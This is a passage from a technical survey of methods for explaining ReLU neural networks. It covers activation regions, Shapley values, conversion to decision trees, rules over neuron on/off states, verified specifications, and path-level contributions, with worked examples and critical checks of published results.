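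A second comparison gives firmer evidence. For each pixel in turn, Gopinath and colleagues asked a solver whether some permitted value of that pixel would change the label while the activation pattern stayed the same. Every image had at least one such "attackable" pixel, and the image of a 7 had 47. They then checked where these pixels stood in the three rankings:

| Score | Images whose top 39 pixels include every attackable pixel | Images whose top 39 include none | Most pixels tried before the first success |
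|---|---|---|---|
| *coi* | 4 | 0 | 21 |
| *co* | 1 | 4 | 169 |
| *abs* | 1 | 5 | 254 |

The *coi* score did best by a wide margin, though three of its four perfect results were for images with only one attackable pixel. Its lead makes sense because a pixel's coefficient times its value is how much the label's score would fall if the pixel dropped to zero. In the paper's worked example, turning one pixel black makes the network classify a 3 as an 8. Changing the two pixels with the highest *coi* scores flipped the label on seven of the ten images.

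These attacks stay inside one activation region, where the affine map is exact, so its coefficients should predict them well. The predictions could probably be improved by using the difference between two labels' formulas, since a label changes when another label's output overtakes it. All three pixel scores use only one label's formula. The experiment covers only ten images and one very small network, and it does not test whether the highlighted pixels help a person understand the decision.

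### Comparing an input with a baseline

People often want to know why an output differs from the output for some ordinary or neutral case, and the local affine map may give the wrong answer. SHAP, a popular method for such questions, divides the difference between the output for an input and the output for a baseline among the input's features. It replaces the baseline's values with the input's values one at a time, records each change in the output, and averages each feature's changes over all possible orders. These averages are called Shapley values, a concept from game theory.

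*Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (Villani and McBurney, 2023) shows that Shapley values are easy to compute if every mixture of the input and the baseline lies in the same activation region. Each feature's Shapley value is then its coefficient times its difference from the baseline. For the input (1, 4) and the baseline (2, 5), all four mixtures follow the path 1, 1, 1. The Shapley value of x1 is −2·(1 − 2) = 2 and that of x2 is 0. Their sum is the rise in the output from 1 at the baseline to 3 at the input.

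Now change the baseline to (0, 0), where the output is also 1. The same formula gives −2 for x1 and 0 for x2, which adds up to a fall of 2, although the output rises by 2. The mixtures now lie in different regions:

| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 |
| (0, 4) | 5 |
| (1, 4) | 3 |

If x1 changes first, the output stays at 1, and changing x2 then raises it by 2. If x2 changes first, the output rises by 4, and changing x1 then lowers it by 2. Averaging over the two orders gives Shapley values of −1 for x1 and 3 for x2. So x2 accounts for more than the whole difference of 2 from the baseline, even though its coefficient on the execution path for (1, 4) is zero. Both numbers are correct, because the coefficient describes only small changes to (1, 4), while the Shapley value covers the whole change from (0, 0).

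Villani and McBurney expect that replacing a value will usually move the input to another region, and they also prove a general formula for that case. The formula requires the affine map for every mixture of original and replacement values. The number of mixtures doubles with each additional input, so 35 inputs give about 34 billion.

### Writing out the whole network

If one path gives one formula, all the paths together give the whole function. For the example network, the complete list fits into a short program:

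```
if x2 - x1 > 0:
    if x1 + x2 - 4 > 0:
        if 6 - 2*x1 > 0:       return 5 - 2*x1
        else:                  return -1
    else:                      return x2 - x1 + 1
else:
    if x1 + x2 - 4 > 0:
        if 6 - x1 - x2 > 0:    return 5 - x1 - x2
        else:                  return -1
    else:                      return 1
```

This program is a decision tree with six leaves, one for each execution path that can occur. Unlike the neuron-by-neuron program, it tests only the original inputs, and each run executes only the lines on one branch.

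Schlüter, Nolte and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Rigorous Understanding of Neural Networks via Semantics-preserving Transformations*, build such trees by symbolic execution. Their procedure keeps track of the steps still to run, the affine map so far and the path condition. It begins with the map that returns the input unchanged:

1. At an affine step, it combines the step with the map so far. The path condition stays the same.
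2. At a neuron's ReLU, it splits in two. One copy assumes that the neuron's formula is at least 0 and keeps it. The other assumes the opposite and replaces the formula with 0.
3. When no steps remain, the current map becomes a leaf.

The result is a typed affine decision structure, a tree in which every test is an affine inequality. Villani and McBurney also prove that every fully connected ReLU network has an exactly equivalent tree. They extend the formulas for the affine maps to convolutional, recurrent and graph networks (which process data about objects and the links between them). The formulas stop being affine if a network multiplies the outputs of two layers, as some recurrent networks do, because the product of two affine maps contains products of inputs.

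For most practical networks, a full tree would have too many leaves to write out. The methods run on real data therefore include only the paths the data follow.

Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020), in *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, do this by running every training example through the network, collecting the distinct activation patterns and computing the affine map for each. Monke and colleagues do something similar with their conversion algorithm, RENTT, but arrange the patterns in a tree. Their results show how quickly the output grows:

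| Work | Hidden neurons | Data | Size of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudjianto and colleagues | 5 + 5 | home loans, 55 inputs | 62 affine maps |
| Sudjianto and colleagues | 20 + 20 | 506 house-price records, 13 inputs | 155 affine maps |
| Sudjianto and colleagues | 40 + 40 + 40 + 40 | 9,871 credit records, 35 inputs | 7,423 affine maps |
| Monke and colleagues | 8 + 4 | 1,728 cars, 6 inputs | 398 tree nodes |
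| Monke and colleagues | 64 + 32 | 581,012 patches of forest, 54 inputs | 7,638,684 tree nodes |

The number of affine maps depends on more than the number of neurons. When Sudjianto and colleagues trained the same design, with four layers of 40 neurons, on a wavy curve with a single input, it produced only 64 maps.

Monke and colleagues also timed RENTT on datasets of 150 flowers, 768 patients and 1,728 cars. The time grew roughly as N^1.3 to N^1.5. They extrapolate that a network with 10,000 hidden neurons would take between 3 and 30 minutes and need 31 to 630 gigabytes of memory. By the same kind of extrapolation, an earlier exact algorithm would take about 6 × 10^49 years. But this comparison makes RENTT look more scalable than it is. A tree that contains only observed paths has at most one leaf per example, so a tree built from 150 flowers has at most 150 leaves, however large the network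 is. With the many examples in the forest data, a network with fewer than 6,000 weights and biases turns into a tree with more than 7 million nodes.

### Does this make the network a white box?

Villani and McBurney describe the equivalent trees as white boxes, meaning models whose workings a person can inspect and follow. They say the trees let us "fully comprehend the global behaviour of the network", but acknowledge that finding and storing all the regions is a challenge.

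The claim is reasonable for small networks. The six-leaf program above is easier to understand than the network it came from. Monke and colleagues trained a 12-neuron network to return the absolute value of its input, and RENTT recovered the expected formulas, with a coefficient of −1 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones. *AffineLens* (2026) presents a method of searching for affine regions and shows the regions of a two-input classifier, along with the line where its answer changes.

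Sudjianto and colleagues checked the home-loan network's predictions of default against what lenders know about credit. With only ten hidden neurons, the network sorted its training records into 62 regions, the largest of which held 2,303 records. Plots of the affine maps showed that a higher credit score lowered the predicted risk and a larger loan relative to the home's value raised it, as a lender would expect. A bank could use a check like this to catch a model that had learned an implausible rule.

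The larger credit network is much harder to read. Its roughly 7,900 training records fall into 7,423 regions, so most regions contain only one record. Sudjianto and colleagues report that 98.2% of regions had either a single record or only one kind of outcome. Each region's affine map has 35 coefficients and a constant, so the maps contain about 267,000 numbers in total, some 40 times as many as the network's roughly 6,400 weights and biases. Each path condition also has up to 160 inequalities, one for each hidden neuron, and each inequality can involve all 35 inputs.

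Regions with only one record are also a problem, because one record cannot confirm the slopes of a formula. The formula describes the network's behaviour exactly, but the data give little reason to think its slopes reflect anything real about borrowers. Sudjianto and colleagues call the reliability of such formulas questionable and recommend using their plots only for regions with enough records.

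So a tree can be exact and open to inspection but far too long for anyone to understand. Researchers have tried several ways to shorten the explanation, but each has drawbacks.

Keeping only observed paths makes the tree possible to store, but the tree is then exact only for the examples used to build it. Monke and colleagues acknowledge that a new input may follow a path that the tree does not contain. Adding the missing branch requires the original network, so the tree cannot replace it. New inputs would often follow missing paths in the larger credit network, where even the training records rarely shared a region.

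Sudjianto and colleagues group neighbouring regions whose maps have similar coefficients, merge small groups into larger ones nearby, and fit a new linear model to the records in each group. In the home-loan study, this reduced 62 regions to three: a large group with mixed outcomes, one in which about 90% of borrowers defaulted, and one in which about 85% did not. The merged model was also slightly more accurate on new data, where its AUC (the chance that it ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter) rose from 0.832 to 0.839.

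On the larger credit dataset, merging often left a single linear formula. The merged models had an average AUC of 0.805 over 100 repetitions, compared with 0.800 for the original networks. The original networks' thousands of regions had added nothing useful, and Sudjianto and colleagues concluded that a neural network was needlessly complicated for this dataset. Merging did worse when the data were curved, as in a task with two concentric circles, where the average AUC fell from 0.917 to 0.872.

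The merged models are easy to read, but they do not faithfully explain the original network. Sudjianto and colleagues fit the new formulas to the actual outcomes, so the formulas describe the data and can disagree with the network's predictions. In the home-loan study, they still used the original network to decide which of the three formulas applies to each borrower.

Monke and colleagues concede that their trees may be too complex to understand, so they score each input of an example by multiplying its coefficient by its value. This is the *coi* score again, and a backward pass can compute it without building a tree. The tree adds a record of which examples share a region, so one can average the scores within a region or find regions with little data. To score inputs across the whole dataset, RENTT averages over regions equally, so a region with one example counts as much as a region with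 a thousand. Sudjianto and colleagues instead weight each region by its number of training examples.

Monke and colleagues present their RENTT scores as the "ground truth" and compare them with SHAP and two other common methods. The scores typically differed by 150% to more than 10,000% of the average score, which they take as evidence that the common methods fail to describe the network correctly. But some of the disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. On a simple linear function, for example, RENTT and SHAP differed only because SHAP measures from a baseline. For classifiers, the scores may also differ in scale, because RENTT explains the raw outputs before the final activation function. Monke and colleagues note that "importance" has several meanings, and that a comparison like theirs can favour whichever meaning one prefers. Their scores are exact for the affine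 map at each input, but they are not the ground truth about how the output would change if the input moved into another region.

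## Can a few neurons' on/off states account for a decision?

A complete activation pattern usually fits only one example in a dataset, but a partial pattern, with some gates left free, can fit many. A partial pattern helps to explain a decision if it guarantees something about the output, in a rule of this form:

```
whenever these gates have these states, the output has property P
```

P might be "the answer is yes" or "the highest score belongs to the digit 7".

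In the example network, "whenever h2 is off, the answer is yes" is such a rule. When h2 is off, h3 is at least 2, so y is at least 1. The rule covers two of the six patterns that can occur, (1, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 1), and we can apply it without knowing the state of h1. It is also *minimal*, meaning that dropping any of its conditions would make it false. Without its only condition, the rule would give "yes" for every input, but the answer for (4, 5) is no.

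The rule gives a sufficient reason for a "yes", but not the only one. The input (1, 4) gets a "yes" with h2 on. No rule about gates alone can guarantee the "yes" for (1, 4), because (2.75, 5) has the same complete pattern and gets a "no". A rule for (1, 4) also needs a condition on the input itself, such as x1 < 2.5.

### Rules about the input and rules about a layer

Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, distinguish two kinds of rule. In an *input rule*, if the pattern includes a neuron, it also includes every neuron that feeds into it. As in a path condition, each gate then becomes a linear inequality in the inputs, so the inputs that meet the rule's conditions form a convex region. "Whenever h2 is off, the answer is yes" is an input rule because h2 receives only the network's inputs. Its region is the half-plane x1 + x2 ≤ 4.

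A *layer rule* sets gates in one layer and leaves all the earlier ones free, for example "whenever h3 is on, y is greater than −1". Four of the six patterns have h3 on, so the rule covers four convex regions. Their union isn't convex, because the inputs (2, 8) and (8, −4) both turn h3 on but their midpoint, (5, 2), turns it off.

Layer rules can therefore group inputs that look quite different but that the network treats alike by the time they reach that layer. The choice of layer matters, though, because, as Gopinath and colleagues warn, layers too close to the output give uninteresting rules. The rule "Whenever h3 is off, the answer is no" is true, but it does little more than repeat the definition of y.

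### Two ways to find a rule

Finding the rule with the fewest conditions could mean checking an exponential number of patterns. Gopinath and colleagues instead start from the complete pattern of one input and relax it. For the input (0, 0), whose pattern is 0, 0, 1, the method runs as follows:

1. Ask a solver whether the complete pattern guarantees the answer. It does, because y = 1 throughout the region.
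2. Free the layers one at a time, starting from the last. With h3 free, "h1 off, h2 off" still guarantees a "yes". With the first layer free as well, the guarantee fails, so the first layer is the critical one.
3. Restore the critical layer and free its neurons one at a time. Freeing h1 does no harm, but freeing h2 breaks the guarantee.

This leaves "h2 is off". If step 1 fails, as it would for (1, 4), the method keeps the complete pattern and adds the inequality the output must satisfy. The number of solver calls is at most the number of layers plus the number of neurons in the widest layer. Each call can still be slow, since the solver must handle all the free gates.

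The second method learns candidate rules from data. Gopinath and colleagues run many inputs through the network, record the gates in one layer, and train a decision tree to predict the network's answer from them. Unlike the trees in the previous section, which test the inputs and reproduce the network exactly, this tree tests gates and only fits the data. Each route from its root to a leaf is a candidate rule. The researchers discard any candidate that an example contradicts and rank the rest by *support*, the number of examples that meet a rule's conditions.

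A solver can then check a candidate rule in a single call. If it finds a counterexample, Gopinath and colleagues tighten the rule by adding every gate in the layer that has the same state in all the supporting examples. If the tighter rule also fails, they try the layer's complete pattern for one example, and if that fails, they drop the candidate.

### How much the rules cover

On a small MNIST classifier with ten layers of ten neurons, the two methods produced 30 rules with very uneven coverage. One layer rule set six gates in the seventh layer and covered 5,333 training images that the network classified as 0. The training set has about 6,000 images of each digit. Another rule set the ten gates of the first layer and covered 3,904 sixes, while a rule for the digit 9 set all 100 gates and covered one image. Some candidate rules failed the solver's check, and the counterexamples were images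 close to real digits that the network labelled differently.

The other test case was ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. It takes the distance, angles and speeds of two aircraft and recommends a turn or reports that the way is clear. Gopinath and colleagues analysed one of its networks, which has six layers of 50 neurons. A candidate rule for "clear of conflict" in the fifth layer had a support of 109,417 out of 384,221 inputs. The solver could not prove this rule, but within five minutes it proved a tighter version that specified the on/off states of 48 of the layer's 50 neurons.

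They also split the layer rule into input rules by adding the on/off states of earlier gates that occurred in the data. The solver proved all 3,600 input rules, in about a minute each, but together they covered just 5,532 inputs, about one and a half per rule. Input rules are convex and easy to prove, but in this network they were hardly more general than complete patterns.

The layer rule also helped prove other properties. To prove that every input in a range gets a certain answer, one can prove that the range forces a pattern and that the pattern forces the answer. The first proof involves only the earlier layers, and the second can be reused for other ranges. For one safety property, this took 7 minutes instead of 31. An attempt to prove another property directly had timed out after 12 hours. Gopinath and colleagues split the work into parallel jobs, the longest of which took 2 hours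 and 10 minutes.

### Proved rules and statistical rules

A proved rule holds for every input that meets its conditions, including untested ones, while a statistical rule has held only for the available data, perhaps with a few exceptions. Statistical rules are much easier to obtain, and some uses can tolerate the exceptions. For example, Gopinath and colleagues used them to speed up a more accurate digit classifier with eight hidden layers. If an image satisfied a rule partway through the network, they returned the rule's answer and skipped the remaining layers. With rules that were at least 98% accurate on separate images, this saved 22% of the running time and lowered accuracy from 99.43% to 99.03%.

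Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025), in *Prophecy*, turned the method into a software tool. It can also learn conditions with thresholds, such as "neuron 1 is at most 1,237", where the earlier rules used only on and off. Their demonstration on a digit classifier shows how far apart data and proof can be:

- A rule for the digit 2 set 15 of the 32 gates in one layer. It had no exceptions in the training data, but only 94.66% of the test images that met its conditions were correctly classified twos. The solver proved that such images cannot receive the labels 4 to 9 and ran out of time on 0, 1 and 3.
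- A rule for the digit 5 had 12 threshold conditions, no exceptions in the test data, and a proof that took 15 seconds. But this rule is about the last layer, which has one neuron per digit. It amounts to little more than "the score for 5 is high and the other scores are lower".

Even the proof for the digit 5 does not cover every input that meets the rule's conditions, because Gopinath and colleagues limit the solver to the ranges of pixel values and neuron outputs found in the supporting examples. The proof does not apply to an image that satisfies the rule but has one pixel outside its range.

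Gopinath and colleagues also tried the tool on CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with captions, to predict when it would correctly tell cars from trucks. The rules tested six or fewer of 263,168 values inside the model. The rule for correct answers had no exceptions in training, but on test images it was right only 66.99% of the time. The published percentages imply that CLIP classified 100 test images correctly and 49 incorrectly. That is also about 67% correct, so the rule did no better than choosing images at random. They say that the rules show potential, but these numbers do not support that. With so many values to choose from and only a few hundred training images, a decision tree can easily find conditions that fit by coincidence.

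### Activation patterns as specifications

To prove that a network behaves correctly, a verifier needs a *specification*, a precise statement of what correct behaviour is. Nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels make a 1, so the usual substitute is to take an image with a known label and require that small changes to its pixels don't change the label. Geng, Le and colleagues (2023) argue in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* that such specifications cover too few inputs. For one MNIST test image of a 1, even the nearest training image differed by 0.53 in some pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing the pixels of that training image by at most 0.2 was enough to make the network classify it as an 8. A proof that the label stays the same around the training image therefore couldn't extend far enough to include the test image.

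They propose using a partial pattern for each label. For every neuron, they count how often it is on across the training images of a digit. If the images agree on its state often enough, that gate goes into the digit's pattern. Lowering the required level of agreement lets more gates in, so fewer images satisfy the whole pattern. Added up over the ten digits, the results for the 10,000 MNIST test images were:

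| Agreement required for each gate | Images that follow their own digit's pattern | Cases of an image following another digit's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9,749 | 208 |
| 99% | 7,815 | 24 |
| 95% | 2,924 | 1 |
| 90% | 778 | 0 |

At 99%, each gate excludes at most one training image in a hundred, but there are hundreds of gates and the exclusions accumulate.

The network had four layers of 256 neurons. For the digit 1, Geng and colleagues proved that the network gives the label 1 to every possible input that follows the 99% pattern. That pattern covers 959 of the 1,135 test images of a 1, or 84%, whereas specifications based on regions around training images covered none. They also proved that no input can follow the 99% patterns of two different digits. With the 100% patterns, they could construct such an input for any pair of digits.

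The proof concerns the label the network gives, which may be wrong. In the 24 cases at the 99% level, an image with one label followed the pattern for another. If a solver proved the rules for those patterns, it would prove that the network labels those images differently from the people who labelled them.

Geng and colleagues also combined the two kinds of specification, so that the proof had to hold only for inputs that both followed the pattern and lay near a given image. They chose seven MNIST images that the network was known to misclassify after small changes. With the 99% patterns, they could verify all seven for changes of up to 0.05 per pixel and six for changes of up to 0.3. The method did less well on a convolutional network for CIFAR-10, with 2,568 ReLU neurons. No pattern existed at 100% agreement, and even with the 90% patterns they verified only three of seven images for changes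 of up to 0.12. Those proofs ruled out only one wrong label per image.

### How many gates can be dropped?

The agreement method includes every gate on which a digit's images agree, whether or not the guarantee depends on it. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, therefore start with such a pattern and free one gate at a time. If the solver can still prove the rule, the gate stays free. Otherwise, they put it back. They applied this to the same digit network and to a breast-cancer classifier with 128 neurons:

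| Label | Gates at the start | Gates left | Test inputs covered at the start | Test inputs covered at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, class 0 | 102 | 31 | 81.40% | 95.35% |
| Breast cancer, class 1 | 93 | 32 | 80.28% | 94.37% |
| Digit 0 | 751 | 480 | 71.51% | 98.78% |
| Digit 1 | 745 | 491 | 70.11% | 98.59% |
| Digit 4 | 712 | 506 | 75.24% | 97.45% |

(The starting coverage for the digit 1 is lower than the 84% in the 2023 paper, although the method and the network are the same.)

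The gain in coverage is large. A pattern counts as a specification here if the guarantee holds for every input that follows it or, failing that, for every such input near a reference image. But each digit's pattern still includes nearly half of the network's 1,024 gates, far more than a few neurons. Some gates may remain only because Geng and colleagues kept a gate whenever the solver's check took more than five minutes. The result can also depend on the order in which they try the gates. "Minimal" means that no single gate can be removed, but a different pattern with fewer gates might also work.

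Trying every gate took more than 700 solver calls per digit. Freeing random groups of gates took about 30 calls and left patterns of 532 to 562 gates that covered 93% to 94% of the test images. A third method looks for misclassified images and compares their gates with the pattern. If such an image matches the pattern in every gate but one, that gate has to stay in the pattern, because freeing it would make the pattern cover the misclassified image.

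This third method needs few solver calls, so Geng and colleagues could use it on VGG-19, a large photograph classifier with 8,192 neurons in the layers they studied. No solver can handle a network of that size, so the resulting patterns are statistical. None of the altered images that Geng and colleagues made to fool the classifier fit the patterns. This is encouraging, but the attacks were designed only to change the label, not to imitate the patterns too.

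### Using gates to speed up a proof

The methods so far include gates in the explanation. *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues, 2026) instead uses gates to help a solver find an explanation about the inputs. This *logical explanation* is a formula about the inputs, and every input that satisfies it gets the same label. The solver first proves that the given input cannot have any other label, then extracts from the proof a looser condition that still rules out the other labels.

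For a deep network, the proof can involve a great many combinations of gates. Kolárik and colleagues reduce the work in two ways. They can *guide* the solver to first try the branch that the given input took, while still allowing it to try the other. Or they can *fix* a gate, which replaces the neuron's if-statement with the branch the input took.

Fixing gates changes the network, so the solver's formula may be wrong for the original. If we fix all three gates as they are for (4, 5), the example network returns −1 for every input. The solver's formula could then wrongly imply that every input to the original network gets a "no". To correct this, Kolárik and colleagues add the condition for each fixed gate to the formula. In the example, the explanation becomes "x2 > x1, x1 + x2 > 4 and x1 ≥ 3", which is the path condition and guarantees a "no". They prove that this correction always works.

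A hybrid method finds a nearby input with a different label and fixes only the gates that have the same state for both inputs. The other gates stay free, so the solver can explore the part of the network that changes at the boundary between the labels.

Kolárik and colleagues tested these methods on three image datasets and two medical ones, using networks with up to 14 layers of 50 neurons. Without guiding or fixing, the solver never finished on heart-attack networks with more than four layers. Fixing every gate was fastest on the medical data and on traffic signs, but it ran out of time on some of the deeper networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. The hybrid was usually the best or second best. VeriX, a leading tool that gives separate limits for each input, was much slower on images and slightly faster on the heart-attack data.

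Fixing every gate confines an explanation to a single activation region. Even so, in the heart-attack networks with up to four layers, the explanation with every gate fixed always covered at least as much as the one with every gate guided, under a setting that keeps explanations close to the given input. Kolárik and colleagues suggest that the region is still large, and that the solver can generalise more easily when all the conditions are linear. So an activation region that holds only one training example may still be larger than what other provable explanations cover. With looser settings, the explanations often overlapped without either containing the other.

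### Rules about neurons that have no known meaning

We can understand the rule "whenever h2 is off, the answer is yes" because we can rewrite its condition as x1 + x2 ≤ 4. A rule with 480 gates spread over four layers is a guarantee that a computer can check, but a person can't tell from it what the images have in common. The researchers offer several ways to address this, most of which translate the rule into something other than neurons.

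In 2019, Gopinath and colleagues suggested two ways to express a rule in terms of inputs. The first finds a box inside the rule's region, with a lower and an upper limit for each input. The second starts from one input that satisfies the rule and removes as many of its values as possible while the remaining values still guarantee that the rule holds. For ACAS Xu, the second method showed that with the distance at 48,608 and the two angles at −3.14 and −2.83, the advice was "clear of conflict" whatever the speeds of the two aircraft. Experts on the system confirmed that this was correct and new to them.

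That worked because the inputs are quantities that experts understand. A box for an MNIST image has 784 ranges, one for each pixel. Gopinath and colleagues show these boxes as pictures with every pixel at its lowest or highest value. Pictures from one input rule looked alike, while those from one layer rule showed the same digit in different handwriting. The researchers suggest that layer rules may capture features that the images share. The pictures are compatible with that but do not identify any such feature.

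A rule can also connect a set of gates to a feature that people can recognise and name, instead of to a label. *Prophecy* describes earlier work that did this, but someone first has to label examples of the feature.

Geng and colleagues made heat maps of the image regions that influenced VGG-19's answer, and found that the maps hardly changed when they removed the neurons outside a label's pattern. They call this strong evidence that the patterns are meaningful. It suggests that the remaining neurons respond to the same parts of the picture as the full network, but it doesn't show what any of them detects there. They leave the interpretation of individual neurons to future work, and expect smaller patterns to be easier to turn into readable rules.

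Kolárik and colleagues' explanations describe inputs directly, but the formulas can take up megabytes, so the researchers rely on other tools to make them readable. One tool takes a few seconds to draw how much each pixel in an image of a digit could darken before the guarantee no longer holds. A person can understand the picture at a glance, but it leaves out most of the formula and doesn't show any neurons.

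## What does one neuron path contribute to the output?

A rule about gates can guarantee an answer, but it does not show how the neurons produce it. For that, one can split the output into the amounts that arrive along different neuron paths. A ReLU returns its total multiplied by its gate, so with gates g1, g2 and g3 the example network is:

```
y = g3·( g1·(x2 − x1) − g2·(x1 + x2 − 4) + 2 ) − 1
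```

Multiplying out the brackets separates the routes:

```
y = g1·g3·(x2 − x1)  +  g2·g3·(4 − x1 − x2)  +  2·g3  −  1
```

For example, the term g1·g3·x2 is the contribution of the neuron path x2 → h1 → h3 → y. It equals the product of the path's weights (here 1), multiplied by the input where the path starts and by the product of the path's gates. Alexandr and Montúfar prove that the coefficients of the affine map decompose in this way at any depth.

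*Playing the network backward* (2026) also tracks the sign of each path's weight product, which is negative when an odd number of the weights are negative. If the inputs cannot be negative, as with raw pixel values, this sign determines whether the path raises or lowers the output, and the image determines only whether the path is active and how much it contributes.

A single path's contribution can change abruptly even though the output changes continuously. At (2.99, 10), the paths through h1 contribute 7.01 and the paths through h2, including its bias, contribute −8.99. At (3, 10), h3 is off and both contributions are zero, but y has only changed from −0.98 to −1.

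### Grouping neuron paths

A one-way complete path, as Lim and colleagues define it, combines the neuron paths that run from all the inputs through the same hidden neurons, such as {h1, h3}, and includes the bias of the first of those neurons. A *multi-way path* has more than one neuron in at least one layer. If it has neurons in every layer, its formula is the sum of the formulas of all the one-way complete paths inside it. There are four of these paths with two neurons in each of two layers, and w^d with w neurons in each of d layers.

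| Neurons | Formula when all are on | Value at (1, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| {h1, h3} | x2 − x1 | 3 |
| {h2, h3} | 4 − x1 − x2 | −1 |
| {h1, h2, h3} | 4 − 2·x1 | 2 |
| Whole network | 5 − 2·x1 | 3 |

The last two rows differ by 1 because of the biases of h3 and y. A multi-way path that contains every active neuron therefore gives the full affine map, except for such later biases. Smaller sets give parts of the map. Adding up the values of all the sets would double-count, because {h1, h2, h3} already includes the other two sets.

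### Contributions that cancel

At (1, 4), the coefficient of x2 is 0 in the full affine map, because x2's effects through h1 and h2 cancel, but it is 1 in the formula for {h1, h3}. If x2 rises from 4 to 5, the output stays at 3, as the full map predicts. The formula for {h1, h3} correctly gives the effect that passes through h1, but it does not correctly predict the output.

*Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) measures how much positive and negative contributions cancel in trained image classifiers. For every neuron in a layer of 128, it adds up the positive and the negative contributions to an output separately. The gross contribution is the sum of their sizes, the net contribution is what remains after they cancel, and the ratio of gross to net measures cancellation. In the example, x1 contributes −1 through h1 and −1 through h2,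 so nothing cancels and its ratio is 1. The seven contributions to the output at (1, 4), including the biases, have a gross of 17 and a net of 3, a ratio of about 5.7.

In three networks trained from different random starting points, cancellation was greater when the paper divided a neuron's contribution among 16,384 neuron paths than among the neuron's 128 outgoing connections. A connection's contribution is the sum of the contributions of the paths through it, and splitting a sum into smaller pieces can never reduce the gross total. Cancellation therefore could not have decreased, so only the size of the increase is informative.

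Gross contributions also depend on how the network is built. Suppose we add two exact copies of h1 to the example and connect them to h3 with weights of 100 and −100. The two copies cancel, so the output and the affine map stay the same for every input. But a path through the first copy now gives x2 a coefficient of 100. A large path contribution is therefore a real part of the network's computation, but it may not affect the output.

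### How Lim and colleagues choose a path

A real network has far too many neuron paths to inspect, so Lim and colleagues build one set of neurons for a chosen class, working back from the output:

1. Take the last hidden layer. Multiply each neuron's value by its weight to each class, which gives its contribution to every class.
2. Apply softmax to each neuron's contributions: raise e to the power of each one and divide by the total. The result for the chosen class is the neuron's score.
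3. Take the neurons with the highest scores, up to a limit called the *width*.
4. Discard any of them whose score is not above one divided by the number of classes, which is 0.1 for ten classes.
5. Move back one layer and repeat, counting only the effects that pass through the neurons already kept. Stop after a set number of layers, called the *depth*.

A neuron that contributes equally to all classes scores exactly 1 divided by the number of classes, so the threshold keeps only neurons that favour the chosen class. A neuron that is off contributes 0 to every class, so it always fails the threshold.

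If the depth is less than the whole network, Lim and colleagues use the full affine map for the layers below, so those layers are unfiltered and contributions within them can still cancel. To visualize the result, they multiply each pixel's value by its coefficient, as the *coi* score does for the full map.

The method is greedy. It works backwards from the output, choosing which neurons to keep in one layer before it considers the next. If it drops a neuron near the output, it never examines the paths through that neuron, even if one of them strongly favours the class.

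Lim and colleagues work through the example at (1, 4) for the answer "yes", with a depth of 2 and a width of 1. The network has only one output, so their displayed formula gives "no" the opposite contribution to "yes". For a contribution c, the score is then e^c / (e^c + e^−c). The scores they print do not match this formula:

| Neuron | Contribution to "yes" | Printed score | Score from the displayed formula |
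|---|---|---|---|
| h3 | 4 | 0.982 | 0.9997 |
| h1 | 3 | 0.953 | 0.998 |
| h2 | −1 | 0.269 | 0.119 |

The printed numbers are values of the logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^−c), which assumes that "no" has a fixed contribution of 0. With two classes the threshold is 0.5, and both versions keep h1 and h3 and reject h2, so the slip does not change the chosen path, {h1, h3}.

Lim and colleagues make another mistake that matters more to their argument. They say that the two routes classify (1, 4) differently, "yes" through h1 and "no" through h2. They add the later biases, which total 1, to each route, getting 3 + 1 = 4 through h1 and −1 + 1 = 0 through h2. But they define "no" as a negative output, and 0 is on the boundary. Adding the 1 to both routes also counts it twice, so the two results sum to 4 when the network's output is 3. The route through h2 lowers the output, but it does not produce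 a "no" by itself.

### Scoring a picture by adding and removing pixels

To compare their pictures with those of other methods, Lim and colleagues used two metrics that Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, proposed for image classifiers. Both metrics need only a ranking of the pixels:

- *Deletion* starts from the full image and sets pixels to zero, a few at a time, from the most important down. After each step it records the probability that the network gives to the class. The score is the area under the curve of these probabilities, and lower is better, because removing the pixels that matter should make the probability collapse early.
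- *Insertion* starts from a blurred copy and restores the original pixels in the same order. Higher is better, because the probability should rise early.

Petsiuk and colleagues wanted to avoid judging explanations against human-drawn outlines of objects. If a network recognises cars partly by the road beneath them, a faithful explanation should highlight the road, but it would score lower for doing so when compared with an outline of the car.

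The altered images can cause the network to misclassify them, though. If the restored pixels form an oval on a plain background, the network may classify the image as a balloon. Insertion uses a blurred background to reduce this problem. Deletion uses a constant value because a good classifier can often infer the contents of a small blurred patch from its surroundings.

Lim and colleagues fine-tuned VGG-16, a standard photograph classifier, on ten classes from the ImageNet collection. They repeated the comparison with ResNet-18, which has a different design, and with a small network for CIFAR-10. Each time they compared seven methods, including their own:

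| Network | Metric | Full affine map, coefficient × value | Best of five other methods | Chosen paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | insertion | 0.883 | 0.928 (Guided GradCAM) | 0.936 |
| VGG-16 | deletion | 0.215 | 0.168 (Blur Integrated Gradients) | 0.179 |
| ResNet-18 | insertion | 0.689 | 0.762 (Guided GradCAM) | 0.805 |
| ResNet-18 | deletion | 0.180 | 0.172 (Integrated Gradients) | 0.179 |
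| Small CIFAR-10 network | insertion | 0.742 | 0.790 (Integrated Gradients) | 0.833 |
| Small CIFAR-10 network | deletion | 0.142 | 0.148 (Integrated Gradients) | 0.239 |

(Integrated Gradients averages the coefficients along a line from a baseline to the image, and the blur version averages them as a blurred image becomes sharp. Guided GradCAM combines a coarse map from a late layer with a filtered backward pass.)

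The chosen paths had the best insertion score on all three networks, though their lead on VGG-16 was small, at 0.008. On deletion they came third of seven on VGG-16, second on ResNet-18 and fifth on CIFAR-10, where the full affine map did best. Lim and colleagues tried many combinations of width and depth and do not say which one produced each score, so some of the lead may come from picking a good setting.

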